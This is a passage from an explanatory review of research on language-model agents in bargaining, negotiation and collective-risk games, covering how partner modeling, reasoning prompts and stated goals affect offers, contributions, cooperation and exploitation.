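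First-order questions brought opening offers 16 cents closer to these ranges than step-by-step reasoning did. But agents that didn't reason at all were 14 cents closer, so thinking about the partner added only about two cents. The gap was wider for accepted offers, which were 25 cents closer with both sets of questions and 26 cents further away with no reasoning. When the researchers accounted for the similarity of repeated games in the same condition, only the 16-cent effect remained significant out of eight effects of reasoning method. The assigned character had a larger effect, which remained significant after this adjustment. Greedy and selfless proposers missed their ranges by about 60 cents more than fair ones did.

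Character also affected whether the players reached a deal. Two fair agents always did, while two greedy ones did in 94% of games.

A smaller test with newer models shows more directly who gained. Each cell shows the proposer's total earnings from ten games with $100 at stake, first without reasoning and then with both sets of questions.

| Model | Greedy proposer, fair responder | Greedy proposer, selfless responder | Selfless proposer, greedy responder |
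|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 → 51 | 85 → 55 | 0 → 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50 → 50 | 90 → 89 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 74 → 56 | 60 → 78 | 30 → 13 |

With a selfless responder, Gemini's greedy proposers earned $30 less when the questions were asked, and GPT-5.4 nano's earned $18 more. Claude's greedy proposers took about nine tenths of the money with or without the questions. The average Gemini game also went from 1.4 rounds to 3.7, so the selfless responders must have refused more offers. They had answered the same questions as the proposers, and thinking about their own interests may have made them harder to exploit. Giving the questions to only one player could separate their effect on proposers from their effect on responders.

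The questions did help GPT-5.4 nano reach deals, raising its total across all six pairings in this test from 38 to 47 of 60 games. Gemini's total rose from 55 to 60, and Claude's fell from 60 to 58.

Yadav and colleagues suspect that training for cooperation keeps models from fully playing greedy characters, and cite Claude's even splits as an example. The rules of the game explain those splits at least as well. Claude's greedy proposers had a deviation score of zero, so they opened by claiming at least $7. They accepted an even split only around the fifth round, after the responder had refused everything else. With a selfless responder, they got about $9 in the first round. They apparently had the same goal in both cases and settled for less only when the responder resisted.

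The prompts also gave selfless proposers conflicting goals, because they told every proposer to maximise its own share. One selfless proposer running on Llama 3.1 concluded that it should split the money evenly, then claimed $8. An October 2026 correction to the study removed a finding, caused by an error in the analysis code, that greedy proposers came closer to human norms when they abandoned greedy strategies. Greedy agents in fact chose a greedy opening in 896 of 899 games.

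### Simulating the partner before each message

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, gave an agent a much more elaborate model of its partner. The agent negotiates with the same partner over many episodes of up to ten turns each. At each of its turns, it goes through these steps:

1. Review: the language model summarises the earlier negotiations and reflects on what to do better.
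2. Brainstorm: it lists several strategies, five by default, and writes a message and a proposal for each.
3. Simulate: for each candidate, a second language model plays the partner and answers. The agent's own model replies, and the two continue until the simulated episode ends.
4. Choose: the harness sends the real partner the candidate that earned the agent the most in simulation.

The simulated partner is a theory-of-mind module that produces whole conversations instead of a single prediction, so the agent can compare the partner's likely reactions to different moves.

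After each episode, the harness adds the finished negotiation to the simulated partner's prompt instead of retraining the model. Before each reply, the model must summarise the real partner's habits from the full record. When it is unsure, it is instructed to assume the outcome that is best for the agent. This encourages the agent to try ambitious demands, whose real results then enter the record. However, the agent could lose a deal if the real partner is less patient than the simulated one.

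The method imitates classical fictitious play, in which a player assumes that the partner will choose each action as often as it has so far. If a partner took an action k times in the first t − 1 episodes, the predicted probability of that action in the next episode is k/(t − 1). Suppose a seller accepts a price of 50 in ten episodes and then insists on 55. After ten more episodes, the formula still gives the old behaviour a probability of one half. A language model that reads the record in order may notice the change sooner, but the method prompts it to produce a simulation consistent with the history and includes no rule for discounting old episodes.

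Liu and colleagues prove that the regret of fictitious play with random noise grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, whatever the partner does. As with Hedge, this bound doesn't ensure a quick response when the partner's behavior changes. It applies to simple games with few moves, while the language-model version only approximates the procedure and omits the noise.

### A bigger share or a bigger total

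In one of the two test games, a seller whose costs are 43 haggles with a buyer who can pay up to 63. Neither knows the other's limit. Any deal creates a total gain of 20, and the price only affects how the players split it. At a price of 53, each player earns 10, and at 48, the buyer earns 15 and the seller 5.

The table shows the average improvement over the same model without the method when the partner runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one variant, a language model judged the candidates instead of simulating their consequences. Another variant kept the simulation but drew the candidates independently, without brainstorming strategies first.

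| Model | Role | Full method | Judge instead of simulation | No brainstorming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Buyer | +3.0 | +0.7 | −1.2 |
| | Seller | +2.8 | +2.1 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3 | Buyer | +10.0 | +4.1 | +1.6 |
| | Seller | +18.5 | +18.1 | +11.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | Buyer | +4.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| | Seller | +14.7 | +10.6 | −1.3 |

The paper doesn't give the unit of the gains. A percentage seems more likely than money, because in money the gain for Qwen3 as seller would be nearly the whole amount available. Simulation clearly helped buyers more than a judge did, but for two of the three sellers the difference was less than one point. Without brainstorming, simulation gave buyers little or no gain, but two of the three sellers still benefited.

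All these figures are the agent's own earnings, and it ranks the candidates by those earnings alone. In haggling, a better price for the agent takes the same number of points from its partner, so the method can raise the joint total only by securing deals that would otherwise have failed. Liu and colleagues don't report how many deals the players reached, so the gains could come from more deals or from better prices.

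In the second game, both players can gain by trading. Each player holds 25 units of a good that it values at 0.5 each and 5 units of another that it values at 2.5 each, and its partner's values are the reverse. If each hands over all 25 units of the good it values less, both gain 50. The best deal for one player that leaves its partner no worse off is to give only 5 of those units and still receive 25. That player gains 60, the partner gains nothing, and the joint gain falls from 100 to 60.

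In this game, the joint total was highest when both players used the simulation method, so two selfish agents can leave less value unclaimed when each models the other. This supports the cooperative view of partner models, but the agents were still pursuing only their own rewards, and a high total can still be split unequally.

With Gemini, choosing among four candidates used about 11 times as many tokens as playing normally and improved results by 12.1. Choosing among ten used about 29 times as many tokens as playing normally, for almost the same improvement (12.7).

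### Strangers in the Concordia contest

A contest at the NeurIPS 2024 conference tested agents with partners they had never met. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe the results for 25 teams. Every entry had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so the teams competed only on the code around it. The agents acted by describing in words what they wanted to do, and another language model, the game master, decided what happened. There were five kinds of situation:

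- Reality show: contestants talk, then play rounds of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.
- Pubs: friends want to spend the evening together but prefer different pubs, some of which close unexpectedly.
- Haggling: fruit merchants bargain over prices.
- Strike: workers can win higher wages if enough of them stop working, but each loses pay by joining in.
- State formation: two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to persuade their own people to keep to it.

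The final scenarios and the other players' strategies were new to the teams. In "resident" scenarios, copies of the agent formed the majority and met a few outsiders. In "visitor" scenarios, the agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the others' habits. An agent can do well as a resident by cooperating with its own copies, so the visitor scenarios are the harder test of understanding unfamiliar players.

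Smith and colleagues rescaled every score so that 0 was the worst possible result in a scenario and 1 the best. The average was 0.43. Only five entries did clearly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Scores were 10 to 20 points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best entries differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion, while the worst were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. In the logs, agents also lost track of their task or made selfish choices.

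The organisers chose most scenarios so that an agent could do well for itself only by finding mutual gains. A selfish agent that understood such a situation would therefore cooperate too. A low score could mean that the agent misread its partners, had the wrong goal or forgot what it was doing. Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed to produce usable answers, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

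One entry's name, "synthetic_tom", suggests that it had a theory-of-mind component. It came tenth of 26 in the main ranking, counting the baseline, and third in an alternative ranking that treated each run separately. The contest compared complete agents, so its results don't show whether any modeling of partners helped or hurt the entry in either ranking.

### Six players and a shared catastrophe

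*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models in a collective-risk game. Six players each start with 40 units and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with probability p.

An equal share of the target is 20 units. If every player pays it, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, which is 36 when the risk p is 10% and 4 when it is 90%. The group therefore does best by paying nothing when p is below one half and by exactly meeting the target when p is above one half.

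When each model played with copies of itself, four of the five paid about 20 units at every positive risk level. Four also paid when the risk was zero, although this could only cost them money. The original prompt never stated a goal, so Huynh and colleagues added a sentence saying that the only thing that mattered was the player's own cash. They also removed moral wording such as "disaster", but a control showed that this change alone had little effect at zero risk. These are the average payments per player:

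| Model | Zero risk, original prompt | Zero risk, own cash stated | 10% risk, own cash stated | 90% risk, own cash stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

The change at zero risk is good evidence about the agents' goals, because the added sentence gave them no new information about the game or the other players. Claude and Gemini apparently knew that paying was pointless and stopped once instructed to care only about their own money. With that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna also responded strongly to the size of the risk. In separate calls with the original prompt, Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly knew whether meeting the target or paying nothing would earn more, yet they paid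 the same amount at low and high risk. Extreme caution could explain those equal payments, but not the payments at zero risk.

The paper's title is too strong where partners are concerned. Huynh and colleagues also seated each model with five scripted players who always paid 0, 2 or 4. For every model except Grok, partner type explained 69–92% of the variation in its payments, while the risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%. The models did react to their partners, but seldom in the most profitable way. When the others always paid 4, the pool reached its target without the agent, and when they always paid 0, it could never get there. Paying nothing was the best reply in both cases, but no model did so consistently.

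Claude, Gemini and Luna stopped or almost stopped paying once the result was certain. Qwen still paid an average of 12 units after the target had become unreachable, and Grok paid an average of 11. The prompt listed every past payment but not the total in the pool, so some of this waste could come from arithmetic errors.

Qwen usually paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. It did this as often when the group needed its payment as when it didn't, so it seems to have followed a fixed pattern rather than reasoned about the other players. Groups of six Gemini copies met the target every time, but groups of five Gemini copies and one Qwen met it in only 11 of 30 games.

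### Reassurance and exploitation

One view is that accurate models of others promote cooperation because they let an agent trust partners who deserve it. The collective-risk game shows how this can work even for a selfish agent. Suppose the agent has to decide at the start whether to pay its 20 units, and believes with probability q that the other five will pay theirs. If they do, its payment secures the target. Otherwise the group fails whatever the agent does. Paying is then worthwhile if

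20 × [q + (1 − q)(1 − p)] > 40 × (1 − p)

The agent should contribute if q is above 11% when the risk is 90%, or above 67% when the risk is 60%. At 60% risk, an agent that underestimates its partners will withhold its share and help cause the failure it expects, so a more accurate estimate can prevent that failure. Hypothetical Minds' high score with a tit-for-tat partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma is consistent with this.

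The opposite view is that agents can use the same knowledge to identify who will tolerate unfair treatment. Claude's greedy proposers took nine tenths of the money when the responder was selfless and half otherwise. GPT-5.6 Luna cut its payments to 10.5 units when grouped with five copies of Grok, which overpaid heavily. This was less harmful than it sounds, because groups with Grok usually reached the target anyway and any money paid beyond 120 units was wasted. A group can therefore have a lower cooperation rate but a higher joint payoff.

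Agents don't need insight to exploit others, either. In a simulation by Huynh and colleagues, agents in a population of six tended to copy whichever model earned more. Qwen spread most because it habitually paid less than its neighbours, regardless of what the group needed. At 90% risk, the groups met the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when the researchers chose the models at random. In a population of 30, Gemini, which paid its exact share, did best at moderate and high risk.

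The evidence fits neither view as a general rule. A selfish agent has a reason to cooperate with a partner who can withhold something it wants, such as a deal or future cooperation, and a better model of the partner helps it see this. If the partner gives regardless of what the agent does, the agent has a reason to take more. *The Memory Curse* adds that correctly expecting defection can keep both players defecting. None of the four studies in this section varied an agent's goal and the accuracy of its partner model independently while recording what everyone earned, so they can't show how much a better model contributes to cooperation or to taking more.

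Anticipating another player's move can also help a group and reward the player who let it down. When five copies of Gemini play with one Qwen and everyone pays 2 units a round, the pool holds 108 units before the last round. Qwen then pays nothing, leaving the group 2 units short of the 120-unit target. If one Gemini foresaw this and paid 4 units instead of 2, the group would reach the target. At a risk of 90%, that Gemini would keep 18 units for certain instead of an expected 2, so even a selfish agent would benefit from paying more. Qwen would keep 22 units, more than anyone else.
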